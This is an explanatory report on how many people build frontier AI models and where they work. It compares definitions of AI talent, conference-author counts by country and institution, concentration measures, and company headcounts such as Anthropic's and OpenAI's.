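# How many people build frontier AI models, and where they work

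## Who counts as a frontier AI researcher

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The best-known examples are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini series. Only a small number of developers, most of them in the United States and China, build such models. They need chips, electricity, data and skilled people, and the people are harder to count than the chips or electricity. Published totals of "AI researchers" or "AI talent" range from under a thousand to several hundred thousand, mostly because they differ in whom they include.

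Governments want to know how many frontier AI researchers there are so that they can set talent policy. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* examined whether the United States trains and keeps enough of them. People who propose slowing AI development want the number because limiting a few organisations with scarce staff is very different from limiting a skill that thousands of firms could hire. Some people also worry that few people can build advanced AI or correct it. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there?*, argue that outside a handful of leading labs and academic groups, few organisations can do difficult alignment work (making AI systems behave as their developers intend) at any speed.

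### What training a frontier model involves

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or "weights". A training run is the computation that sets the weights from data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI, divides development into stages that overlap in practice.

To build a frontier model, developers first collect text, images and other material from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful content, and convert the rest into a form the model can learn from. This takes engineers who write filtering software and researchers who understand how the mix of material affects the model. It also takes large numbers of people who label examples by hand, often under cross-border contracts. Counts of AI researchers mostly leave out these labellers.

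Pre-training depends on hardware more than any other stage. Over weeks or months, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process billions or trillions of examples, from which the model learns broad knowledge. Pre-training specialists choose the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers and connections), set its size, and watch the run for signs that learning has gone wrong.

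Keeping that many chips working on one calculation is a specialised job. An executive at Databricks, a data-software company, told The Verge (2024) that scaling up a model takes infrastructure talent and not, strictly, AI talent. The Council of Economic Advisers similarly distinguishes a "software side", which covers people who curate data, design models and write training algorithms, from a "hardware side", which covers people from chip designers to data-centre technicians. The Council acknowledges that the two sides overlap, because hardware experts often sit on the teams that build models.

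Post-training then turns the raw model into something useful. It includes further training on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can come from human judgement or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check of the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates this stage as moderately computation-intensive and very labour-intensive, although artificial data now saves some of the labour. According to the same report, gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. If that is right, people who can invent good training tasks and reliable checks now matter more than they did.

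Developers alternate between post-training and evaluation until the model meets their specification, so they need people who can design hard tests and notice when a model passes one for the wrong reason. Product engineers then connect the model to a chat interface, content filters and other tools.

A contributor list, the names a developer credits in a model's technical report or announcement, gives some idea of how the jobs divide. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, groups the contributors to a family of models under pre-training data, architecture, pre-training software, pre-training, evaluation with safety and release, and infrastructure. The work is less neatly divided than such a list suggests. At least four people listed under data also appear under architecture, so adding up the headings would count them twice.

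### From everyone with AI skills to the core group

It helps to think of the workforce as groups that sit roughly inside one another.

The widest definition counts everyone with AI skills. One crude way to find them is to search résumés for keywords. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025), a study of hiring by American public companies, discarded 135,550 employee records, including some where "ai" was a French verb or "CV" meant curriculum vitae instead of computer vision. These were about 9.5% of the sample, which implies an original pool of roughly 1.4 million people. Very few of them can have worked on a frontier model.

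A narrower group has produced public work, such as a paper, a patent, a dataset or a model. The *2026 AI Index report* (2026), an annual statistical survey from Stanford HAI, uses figures from the data company Zeki to count 220,520 "AI authors and inventors" in the United States in 2025, ahead of India with 50,460 and Germany with 48,520. The data exclude China. The charts label these people "top" talent, but that label is generous because healthcare and bioinformatics is among their most common specialities.

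Older totals include still other groups. In 2017 the Chinese technology company Tencent estimated that there were 300,000 AI "researchers and practitioners" worldwide, a third of them students. The news report *Tencent says there are only 300,000 AI engineers worldwide* also cited an independent lab's guess that 10,000 people had the skills to lead a serious new AI project. Tencent's worldwide figure and Stanford's 220,520 for one country use definitions too different to show growth over the eight years between them.

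Many studies use a stricter test and count only people with a paper at NeurIPS, the large annual machine-learning conference. They often treat this group as representative of leading AI researchers in general. The Economist has pointed out that it may not be a fair sample, because Chinese academics often need such papers for promotion, while leading American researchers increasingly work in labs that publish little. The test therefore misses some people at the very front of the field who have no recent papers.

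The next group is the technical staff of the leading developers, meaning employees who do research or engineering rather than sales, legal, support or other work. Writers often use a company's total headcount as if it counted only technical staff. The core group is the part of the technical staff whose main work is designing and running the training of frontier models. In late 2024, The Verge's interviewer asked the Databricks executive whether fewer than 1,000 researchers could build a new frontier model, and the executive said yes. That was one person agreeing to a round number, and an employer in a bidding war for researchers has a strong incentive to see the pool as small.

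Schons and colleagues arrived at a similar figure of about a thousand, but for almost entirely different people. They estimated that 403 IT consultancies, with 3.27 million employees between them, employ 1,121 machine-learning researchers, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165. Their method scored LinkedIn profiles with keyword filters and language models. On test CVs, it recognised 79% of the qualified people and correctly rejected 92.6% of the rest. Wrongly flagging the other 7.4% among 3.27 million people would produce about 240,000 false researchers, so the final estimate depends heavily on prior assumptions about how rare the skill is. The same tool found 9 researchers among Anthropic's roughly 2,000 employees, which the team calls implausibly low.

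They also ran a practical test, which is more informative than the CVs. Eight firms spent three days on a real research-engineering task, and three scored above 90%. So there are capable people outside the famous labs. But even the strong firms wanted an outside "vision holder" to set the research direction. Choosing the right task is a different ability from carrying out a hard one well, and the core group needs both.

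| Group described | Published figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI terms on their CV | about 1.4 million records (arithmetic) | *AI Spillover is Different*: the sample before the removal of false matches |
| "Researchers and practitioners" | 300,000 | Tencent's estimate for the world in 2017, students included |
| "Authors and inventors" | 220,520 | Stanford HAI: United States only, 2025 |
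| Machine-learning researchers in consultancies | 1,121 (252 to 3,165) | Schons and colleagues: 403 firms, none of them a frontier developer |
| Able to build a new frontier model | under 1,000 | The Verge: one executive's answer, 2024 |

Degrees do not determine who counts as a frontier AI researcher either. American universities awarded only 205 doctorates labelled "artificial intelligence" in 2022, against 1,484 in computer science, and the Council of Economic Advisers notes that OpenAI has hired researchers straight out of high school. Pay is also an imperfect guide. The Council puts labour at 29 to 49% of total costs at labs that train frontier models, and *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a study of AI as an instrument of national power, describes the few people highly skilled at this work as the tip of a very large pyramid, with pay packages of hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Such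 pay suggests that these people are scarce, but it also reflects rich companies bidding against each other for the same people, so it is weak evidence of how many others could learn the job.

### Four meanings of "from"

Statements about where AI researchers are "from" conflate four different facts. Country of origin, in the studies relevant here, means the country of a person's first degree. Country of work is where the person works now. The employer's headquarters may be in another country, and citizenship is a legal status that cannot be inferred from the other three. For example, an Indian citizen who took a first degree in Singapore and works in London for a Californian company could accurately be counted under India, Singapore, the United Kingdom or the United States.

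*Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, from the think tank MacroPolo, distinguishes the countries of each author's undergraduate and graduate degrees, the country where the author now works, and the country of the employer's headquarters. A researcher at Tencent's American office therefore counts as working in the United States for a Chinese organisation. *Technical Tiers*, from the Berlin think tank interface, also separates location from origin, charting the AI workforce once by country of employment and again by country of origin.

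Estimates of where AI researchers come from can depend heavily on what is measured. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* reports that people of American and Chinese origin make up 75% of the top-tier researchers at institutions in the United States, up from 58% in 2019. It bases origin on where researchers earned their first degrees, so the figure doesn't show how many are Chinese citizens or how many will stay in the country. The Council of Economic Advisers does measure citizenship, and by its count, 59% of the AI-relevant doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022 went to people who were not US citizens. The Council also misdescribes one of MacroPolo's categories, reporting the share of top researchers who worked in "U.S. companies" when MacroPolo had counted institutions, including universities.

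Some statistics combine where researchers come from with where they work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that countries other than the United States and China could together build competitive frontier models, and supports this with the figure that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers "originate from or currently work in" such countries. Someone who left Canada after a first degree and has worked in California ever since would count towards the 87. The figure could therefore be true even if most of these researchers already work in the United States or China. The Initiative also suggests that governments could "call home" leading researchers, which implies that at least some do.

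Where researchers trained is another complication. Johnston and Zegart (2026), in *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, studied contributors to the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and found 80 who had an American affiliation at some point in their careers, most of whom now work in China.

### How to measure concentration

Whether researchers cluster in a few places or employers is a separate matter from how many there are, and it needs its own measure. The concentration index is the sum of the squared shares:

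H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here n is the number of places or employers, and each s is the fraction of all researchers in one of them, so the shares add up to 1. Economists use this sum, called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. Squaring gives large shares extra weight. The inverse, 1/H, is the effective number of places or employers, meaning how many equal-sized ones would give the same H. If four employers have a quarter of the researchers each, H is 0.25 and the effective number is 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, H rises to 0.52 and the effective number drops to about 1.9.

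Across the 21 countries in Stanford HAI's chart of authors and inventors, the American share is 42%, H is about 0.21, and the effective number of countries is about 4.8 (calculated from the chart). China is missing from the chart, but this affects the index less than one might expect. If China had exactly as many authors and inventors as the United States, the American share would fall to 30%, but the effective number would rise only to about 5.2, because two countries would dominate instead of one. The index is useful for comparing the same kind of group over time or across definitions, but it cannot correct for a bad definition of the group. Figures for countries, cities and employers are not comparable with one another.

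### Tacit and codified knowledge

AI development depends on particular people to the extent that they know things others can't look up. Codified knowledge is recorded in papers, code, manuals or model files, which others can copy without the people who made them. Tacit knowledge is unwritten skill that people learn by doing and from colleagues. For example, a published recipe may list every setting of a training run, but the ability to tell harmless fluctuations in the measurements from signs that the run can't be saved tends to stay with people who have watched many runs.

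Databricks' spending on its DBRX model gives a rough idea of what inexperience costs. In 2024 the company said that it had spent $10 million on the training run. Its chief executive later said, in Newcomer's *Databricks CEO Ali Ghodsi*, that the computing cluster had cost about $20 million, of which only $4 million went on the run that produced the model. The remaining $16 million or so went on downtime, false starts and the mistakes of inexperience. Most of the money went on learning how to train the model, but $16 million overstates what the company lost through inexperience, because experienced teams pay for failed experiments too.

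Meanwhile, more of the know-how is being written down. Open research projects now release training data, recipes and partly trained models for others to study, as *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes, even as training pipelines become more elaborate. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes how know-how also spreads without full publication, as researchers gossip and change jobs and outsiders reconstruct methods from scraps of public information. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, using limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, several other labs soon released similar models. Developers can also extract some know-how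 from the models themselves through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, sometimes with as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation requires a stronger model to copy from, it helps followers but cannot by itself push the frontier forward.

If most of the relevant knowledge is written down, a developer that loses staff can hire able replacements, give them the files and expect to lose some months. If much of it is tacit, the replacements must relearn it through expensive failed runs, and some of it may never be recovered. The longest record of this happening comes from former weapons programmes. But researchers also take their tacit knowledge with them when they change labs. The lab they leave may suffer badly while the field as a whole loses nothing, so one company's dependence on its people is poor evidence of how much AI development as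 a whole depends on them.

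## What conference papers show about numbers and countries

Most published claims about which countries leading AI researchers work in are based on NeurIPS papers. These papers are convenient evidence because they are public, they list authors and their employers, and reviewers have already rejected roughly three-quarters of submissions. However, people who publish research there may never have worked on a frontier model.

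### From papers to countries

MacroPolo set the pattern with a first tracker in 2020, which used the 2019 conference, and an update in 2023, which used the 2022 conference. Its procedure starts from the list of accepted papers: 1,428 for 2019 and 2,671 for 2022. (MacroPolo also prints 2,761 for the second year, but only 2,671 fits its stated acceptance rate of 25.7%.)

The team then drew 175 papers at random from the first conference and 186 from the second and included every author, which gave 675 and 867 people respectively. The researchers searched LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources to find each person's undergraduate university, highest graduate degree finished or under way, current employer, and whether they were still a student. They assigned a country to each degree and job. Where an author listed several affiliations, the team used the one that matched the email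 address on the paper. A professor who spends most of the week at Google but gives a university email address therefore counts as an academic.

Sampling whole papers saves work but makes the estimates less precise. Co-authors often share an employer, so 867 authors from 186 papers provide less information than 867 authors picked separately. MacroPolo gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points at 95% confidence, about what a random sample of 186 would produce. Treating the 867 authors as independent would have given a margin of about 3 points, which is too small.

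MacroPolo describes the people it finds this way as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers. But the 20% is the share of submitted papers that the conference accepts, and it doesn't measure how people who submit papers compare with people who don't.

For its "most elite" group in 2022, MacroPolo looked up all 955 people who wrote the 190 papers that the conference chose for oral presentation, just under 2% of submissions. It found that the United States was by far the most common place for them to work. In 2019 the conference chose only 0.5% of submissions for oral presentation, so that year's group was more select. A change in the group's make-up between the two years could therefore come from the conference's decisions about how many papers to choose.

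### Results from 2019 to 2025

In the 2019 sample, 59% of authors worked at American institutions and 11% at Chinese ones. By 2022, MacroPolo put the American share at 42% and the Chinese share at 28%. The American share fell by 17 points and the Chinese share rose by the same amount, while sampling error alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 10 points between samples of this size. The combined share of all other countries was 30% in both years.

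Much of the change began in Chinese universities. The share of authors with a first degree from China rose from 29% to 47% in three years, and more of them took jobs at home. India had a similar but weaker trend. Nearly all of its top-tier researchers worked abroad in 2019, but by 2022 a fifth had stayed. Across all countries, 42% of authors worked outside their country of origin in 2022, down 13 points from 2019. MacroPolo calls these people "foreign nationals", although its data cover degrees, not citizenship. Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed part of the 2019 sample to see who left the United States.

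MacroPolo has closed, but The Economist repeated its analysis on the 2025 conference. According to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, The Economist found that half of the presenting researchers had begun their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019. "Begun their careers" almost certainly means "took a first degree", because 29% is also MacroPolo's 2019 figure for Chinese first degrees. About 37% of the leading researchers now work in China. Nine of the ten undergraduate universities with the most researchers at the conference are Chinese, led by Tsinghua University in Beijing.

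The Economist found that nearly 70% of the researchers with a Chinese first degree were in China in 2025, more than double the 2019 share, and that around three-fifths had gone on to further study there. This roughly fits MacroPolo's figures. In 2019, 29% of authors were Chinese-trained and 11% worked in China, so at most 38% of the Chinese-trained authors had stayed, even if everyone working in China had also studied there. The same calculation gives a maximum of 60% for 2022, which is consistent with a rise to nearly 70% by 2025.

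The figures also imply that almost everyone in the Chinese workforce took a first degree in China. If half of all authors did so and nearly 70% of those work there, they account for close to 35 points of China's 37% share. The United States depends far more on people who studied elsewhere. KrASIA, a business-news site, cites a MacroPolo finding that 38% of the top researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. MacroPolo puts American and Chinese origin together at 75%, so about 37% had American first degrees and about a quarter came from other countries.

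Shares can give a misleading impression of how author numbers changed, because the conference grew so much. KrASIA reports 21,575 submissions and 5,290 accepted papers for 2025. The *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* from Paper Copilot, a website that compiles conference statistics, covers all authors instead of a sample. It lists 12,046 in China, 9,058 in the United States, 1,120 in South Korea and 1,044 in the United Kingdom, followed by Germany, Singapore, Canada and Australia. Multiplying MacroPolo's average number of authors per paper by the number of accepted papers gives rough totals for the earlier years.

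| Conference | Accepted papers | All authors | In the United States | In China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,428 | about 5,500 | about 3,250 | about 600 |
| 2022 | 2,671 | about 12,450 | about 5,200 | about 3,500 |
| 2025 | 5,290 | over 26,000 | 9,058 | 12,046 |

The first two rows are calculated from MacroPolo's samples. The last uses Paper Copilot's counts, and its total covers only the eight countries listed there. The rows are not strictly comparable, because someone with three papers probably counts three times and Paper Copilot's data include 251 rejected papers. But these details are much too small to explain the growth. The number of authors based in the United States nearly tripled while the American share fell, and the number in China grew about twentyfold from a small base. Most of the drop in the American share therefore comes from new authors in China, and it doesn't show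 that researchers left the United States.

### How concentrated the authors are by country

The concentration index gives a single figure for this spread. It needs an American share for 2025 to go with China's 37%, and Paper Copilot's counts narrow the range. If its 12,046 authors in China are 37% of everyone, the 9,058 in the United States are about 28%. If the eight listed countries had supplied every author, the American share would be 35%. Suppose, then, that it is 32%, and that ten other countries split the remaining 31% equally, with 3.1% each:

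H = 0.37² + 0.32² + 10 × 0.031² ≈ 0.137 + 0.102 + 0.010 ≈ 0.25

The effective number of countries is about 4.0. It does not depend much on the assumed American share, since a share of 28% gives 4.4 and a share of 35% gives 3.7. The calculation also assumes that the remaining 31% is split equally among ten countries. Spreading it over hundreds of countries would raise the effective number only to about 4.2, though giving all of it to one country would cut it to 3.0.

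The same calculation on MacroPolo's shares, again with the remainder split over ten countries, gives 2.7 effective countries in 2019 and 3.8 in 2022. By this measure, authorship became less concentrated because the two largest countries' shares became more equal. Their combined share stayed at 70%, which is also relevant to how many governments would have to agree on a policy.

### How the counting rule changes the result

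There are three common ways to credit institutions when a paper's authors work at more than one. A full count gives each institution one point. A fractional count divides one point among them. A first-author count gives the whole point to the first author's institution, on the reasoning that the first author usually did most of the work.

If Tsinghua, Peking University and Stanford write one paper together and MIT writes another alone, a full count gives each institution one point per paper, so China and the United States get two points each. A fractional count divides one point equally among the institutions on each paper, so China gets two-thirds of a point and the United States gets one and a third. Full counting favours whichever country puts more institutions on each paper.

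After the April 2026 meeting of ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, a computer scientist ranked the institutions behind more than 5,000 accepted papers, and his chart went viral. On a full count among the top 50 institutions, mainland China had about 44% and the United States about 32%. The South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) also gives his fractional results, which eliminated China's 12-point lead and put mainland China at 28.1% and the United States at 28.3%.

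The counting rule may not fully explain that. The two shares add up to 76% in the first version and 56% in the second, which suggests that the second covered all institutions, not just the top 50. If American papers are spread across more mid-ranked universities than Chinese papers are, cutting the list at 50 removes more American papers under either rule. Tsinghua ranked first under both rules, with 332 papers on the full count and 174 when only the first author's institution counted. Nearly half of the papers it contributed to therefore had a first author from elsewhere.

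China's 44% excludes Hong Kong, which had another 7.7%. If the two are counted together, as MacroPolo does, China has more than half of the top-50 total.

Country totals also depend on whether a count assigns researchers at multinational companies by workplace or by headquarters. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, has offices in San Jose and Seattle, and Microsoft has AI research facilities in Beijing. A government planning visa policy needs to know where people work, while a count by headquarters is needed to see which companies direct the research.

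American institutions do better when only the top papers are counted. AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026) found that Chinese institutions accounted for about 40% of author affiliations on ICLR poster papers and 30% on oral papers, which only 4% of papers are chosen to be. American institutions accounted for about 30% on posters and 40% on orals. This agrees with MacroPolo's finding for 2022 that the American lead was greatest at the very top. It is debatable whether a small committee's choice of oral papers is a better guide to quality than the larger number that reviewers accepted.

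China's share of the field tends to look larger when measured by citations, the other common measure. MacroPolo rejected citations partly because survey papers attract them easily and groups of authors can cite each other to raise their scores. It also noted that China's share in citation studies becomes much larger as the dataset grows and the threshold for inclusion drops.

### Institutions, cities and a wider count

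AI World, a tool that maps the AI field worldwide, covered every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025), in *From Beijing to San Francisco*, took the authors' affiliations from OpenReview, the website where researchers submit and review papers. They identified three hubs, Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco, and noted strong showings by universities in Abu Dhabi, Singapore and South Korea. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) adds, from the same analysis, that China overtook the United States in papers presented and that Tsinghua replaced Google as the largest contributor.

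For ICLR 2026, AI World switched to the affiliations printed in the papers, which it considers more robust than OpenReview registrations. Registrations can mislead when researchers change jobs, since someone who did the work as a student in Toronto and then joined Google may appear under Google. AI World also counted every active affiliation on a paper, so a professor with a part-time job at a company could appear under both the university and the company, whereas MacroPolo would have picked one.

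The details of the ranking depend on these choices. AI World put Google second and Peking University third. Paper Copilot reverses them, with 607 authors for Peking University and 550 for Google. It puts Tsinghua first with 859, and the other five institutions in its top eight are all in mainland China or Hong Kong. In MacroPolo's ranking for 2022, a fractional count of a longer list, 60% of the top institutions were in the United States. These lists are three years apart and differ in method in two ways, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is real.

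Research that reaches NeurIPS comes from a great many institutions, and no single employer dominates. Tsinghua's 859 authors are about 3% of those in Paper Copilot's eight countries, and the top eight institutions together have about a sixth. Even if every other institution were as large as the eighth, the effective number of employers would be above 50, and the true figure must be a good deal higher. The training of frontier models is probably concentrated in fewer places because it costs so much.

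Digital Science, a research-technology company, counted researchers across a much larger body of work, using its database of publications, grants and patents. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) summarises the results. AI publications worldwide rose from just under 10,000 in 2000 to 60,000 in 2024, when 156 Chinese institutions each published more than 50 AI papers. China has 30,000 active AI researchers. Future Campus' *China Has AI Lift Off* gives totals of 20,000 for the European Union and 10,000 for the United States.

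These numbers appear to conflict with a more widely repeated claim. The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent* states that China has more active AI researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined, and City AM attributes the same claim to Digital Science. But the American and EU figures already add up to 30,000 without Britain. The Economist may have had newer or unrounded numbers. Digital Science's summary also reports that China's output of AI publications in 2024 matched the combined output of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, and somebody may have turned that count of papers into a count of people.

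The American total of 10,000 also looks low. Paper Copilot counts 9,058 American-based authors at a single conference, and it is unlikely that nine in ten of the country's AI researchers appeared there in one year. Repeat appearances probably inflate the conference figure, and Digital Science may apply a strict test for who is active. Stanford HAI's count of American "authors and inventors" is 22 times as high. None of these totals is much use as an absolute number. Comparing countries within one source is safer if that source treats each country alike.

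### How well NeurIPS authors stand for frontier researchers

The arguments so far concern how to count authors. A separate doubt is whether authors are the right people to count.

The Economist objects that many leading American researchers now work in labs that publish little, so conference papers may miss them. The South China Morning Post names Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance, Tencent, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and Google as strong contributors at ICLR 2026, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. This gives the objection some support, though only a hint, because the newspaper's list isn't a full ranking.

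Some Chinese developers publish more freely. Researchers from Alibaba's Qwen team, which builds one of the best-known Chinese model families, led one of the three best papers at NeurIPS 2025. If this pattern is general, conference counts include a larger share of Alibaba's researchers than of Anthropic's, and they understate the American share of the people who train frontier models. Praas and colleagues mention that many leading authors now work at both a university and a major AI lab, so the counts do include some lab researchers, though possibly under the university's name.

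Most NeurIPS authors have probably never trained a large model. The Databricks executive quoted earlier agreed that fewer than 1,000 people could build a new frontier model. Even if each of them had a paper at NeurIPS 2025, they would fill only about 4% of the more than 26,000 author places. Five times as many people would still fill only about a fifth.

The subjects of the papers suggest the same. Paper Copilot's list of the most common keywords includes large language models under five spellings, which together appear 584 times across 5,526 papers. At most about one paper in ten therefore carries one of these labels, though authors may have described related work in other words. Many papers on language models also test or analyse a model that someone else trained. Other papers cover a wide range of subjects. The 88 journal papers that NeurIPS (2026) has added to its December programme include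 studies of object detection in images and of multi-armed bandits, the mathematical problem of choosing between options with unknown payoffs. People who do such work may be excellent researchers who could learn to train frontier models, but the count doesn't show that they have.

Students also make up a large part of the total, especially in China. City AM reports that nearly half of China's AI researchers are still in education, against around 30% in the West. If the same proportions hold among NeurIPS authors, removing students would leave about 6,000 in China and 6,300 in the United States, eliminating China's lead of 3,000. This calculation is rough because the proportions may describe a broader group. Whether to leave students out depends on whether the aim is to measure the present workforce or the future one, since today's students are a good guide to who will be available for hire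 in a few years.

Chinese academics are also under more pressure to publish for promotion, so a given number of Chinese researchers will tend to produce more papers. Events in 2026 showed how much official recognition matters. In March, NeurIPS published rules that appeared to bar institutions under American sanctions, including Huawei and the AI company SenseTime. It withdrew them four days later, apologised and blamed a misunderstanding with its legal team. By then the China Association for Science and Technology, an influential state-backed body, had stopped funding scientists to attend.

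The association also changed how it treats the papers themselves, according to UDN's *中國科協：不資助學者參加2026年NeurIPS會議*, a report from Taiwan. When scientists submit their best work to the association's programmes, it will still recognise older NeurIPS papers directly. It will not automatically accept papers from 2026, but authors can ask the relevant scientific society to assess them. It will decide about 2027 and later depending on circumstances. The association says it does not interfere with anyone's decision to submit, and other Chinese institutions can set their own rules.

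Some researchers have still stayed away. A Chinese scientist who has helped run the review process told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit because they feared a paper would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. He spoke before the May deadline, and others may have decided differently. The 2026 conference takes place in December, in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris. If a later count finds fewer Chinese authors there than in 2025, the whole drop could come from people who kept their jobs and sent their papers elsewhere.

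## What company staff figures and job adverts show

Conference papers miss many people at companies that publish little. Staff figures include those people, but also accountants and sales teams. For years outsiders knew the size of the leading AI developers only from interviews, leaks and estimates. That changed for Anthropic in October 2026, when it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Anthropic's official numbers

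A company that wants to list in the United States files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator. Investors can sue over false statements in it, so a staff figure there deserves more trust than one from an interview. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. In it, the company reported about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. The company warns on the cover that the information is incomplete and may change. But Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that an amended version still put the growth over those 21 months at more than fivefold.

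IBTimes UK also reports that headcount rose by about 170% in the year to September 2026, which implies about 1,960 employees in September 2025. Staff numbers therefore roughly doubled in the first nine months of 2025, then multiplied by about 2.7 over the next twelve. The annual growth rate was about the same in both periods, with staff numbers doubling about every eight months.

Earlier, unofficial figures fit this curve well. Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, reported 300 employees in 2023, up from 85 at the start of that year. In November 2024 Anthropic's chief executive said that the team had grown from about 300 to 950 in less than a year, which is very close to the official figure of 940. He said the company had then slowed hiring on purpose to protect quality, and Contrary Research, an investors' research site, quotes him as saying that "talent density beats talent mass".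 If hiring did slow, the slowdown was temporary.

Neither IBTimes UK nor Rai breaks down the 5,300 by function or country. The total covers everyone from researchers to office staff. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* mentions a 2024 advert for someone to manage company leaders' calendars, a job that counts toward the total in the same way as designing training runs.

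Staff numbers are also a poor guide to how much a developer produces. In one year, Anthropic's revenue rose by about 1,200% and its headcount by 170%, so revenue per employee grew nearly fivefold. The company partly credits Claude, which it says wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026.

### OpenAI and the other developers

OpenAI has published nothing comparable. It filed for a listing in June 2026, but Eadicicco and Duffy (2026) report in *OpenAI files for IPO* that it did so confidentially, so the public can't read the filing. According to *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, the chief executive said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026.

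Infobae's *cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026), a press report, puts OpenAI's staff at 4,000 but doesn't date the count. Pasricha's figure for 2023 was 770, up from 375 that February. If staff went from 770 to 4,000 in about three years, they grew by a factor of roughly 1.75 a year, much more slowly than Anthropic's.

OpenAI's figure of 4,000 is undated, so we can't conclude that Anthropic is now the larger company. If the figure was already six months old when Infobae printed it, growth at the same rate would have brought OpenAI to about 5,300 by then, matching Anthropic's number.

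OpenAI has one official staff figure, for its British subsidiary, which has to file annual accounts. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the subsidiary had an average of 110 employees in 2025, up from 55 in 2024, and that its staff cost £258 million that year. A yearly average understates the year-end headcount of a fast-growing company. If the subsidiary grew at a steady rate, doubling each year, it would have had about 150 people by the end of 2025.

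These accounts also give a rare hint of how a frontier developer's staff divide between research and other work. The Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság's *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026) reports that the American parent refunds the subsidiary's costs and adds a margin. Subtracting the £31.7 million pre-tax profit from the £293 million revenue leaves costs of about £261 million, nearly all of them pay. Research and development spending was £117.8 million, about 46% of the pay bill.

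Perhaps half of the money went on research, and since researchers are probably the best-paid employees, they may make up less than half of the staff. This inference is shaky because share awards account for £167.8 million of the pay bill, and if the research figure leaves some of them out, the true research share is higher. But it is fairly safe to say that not all the staff are researchers, because Infobae also lists sales, marketing and government-affairs teams in London.

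| Developer | Latest staff figure | Date | Earlier figure | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,300 | 30 September 2026 | about 940 (end of 2024) | Registration statement, via IBTimes UK |
| OpenAI | 4,000 | Published October 2026; date of count not given | 770 (2023) | Press reports: Infobae, Pasricha |
| OpenAI, British subsidiary only | 110 | Average for 2025 | 55 (average for 2024) | Company accounts, via Ingham and Világgazdaság |
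| Cohere (Canada) | 275 | 2023 | 150 (January 2023) | Press report: Pasricha |

The table has no row for Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or any Chinese or European developer, so it can't be used to compare countries. Cohere's figure is three years old and probably out of date. Even Epoch AI's database of AI companies omits Alibaba, because too little information about it is public.

### Why counts of the same company disagree

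Epoch AI publishes a database of AI companies' staff figures, drawn from statements by the companies, their executives and staff, and from reports in established media. It rates each item "Confident" or "Likely" according to how credible and specific the source is. It avoids commercial databases so that anyone can check where a number came from. It looks for full-time, permanent staff and tries to leave out part-time data contractors, but warns that the companies don't all measure this in the same way.

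Companies reveal staff numbers less often than revenue. To estimate current staff at Anthropic or OpenAI, Epoch AI assumes that growth has continued at the average rate of the previous six months. It also cautions that a count may already be months old when it is reported. At Anthropic's growth rate, a count that is three months old is about 22% too low, and one that is six months old is about 39% too low.

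For a company with many other businesses, Epoch counts the staff of the main AI division, if one covers most of the AI work. At Google, this is Google DeepMind, the London-based division that builds Gemini. Its count is hard to compare with OpenAI's, which includes lawyers, recruiters and salespeople. Many of Google's equivalent staff work outside Google DeepMind, so the count leaves them out. For instance, Google's existing sales organisation sells Gemini. The count may also miss people who do AI research or build AI products elsewhere in Google.

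A lab that is a division of a larger firm can look far smaller than a stand-alone company doing the same work. Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, estimates in *How many employees does Anthropic have?* that 36.3% of Anthropic's staff work in sales and marketing, 34.5% in finance and operations, and 29.1% in engineering. If Anthropic were a division of a larger firm that handled all its sales, marketing, finance and operations, a count of the division would include only about 1,540 of the 5,300 people. The estimate for finance and operations looks implausibly large, but the division would still look much smaller than the stand-alone company even if the non-engineering shares were far lower.

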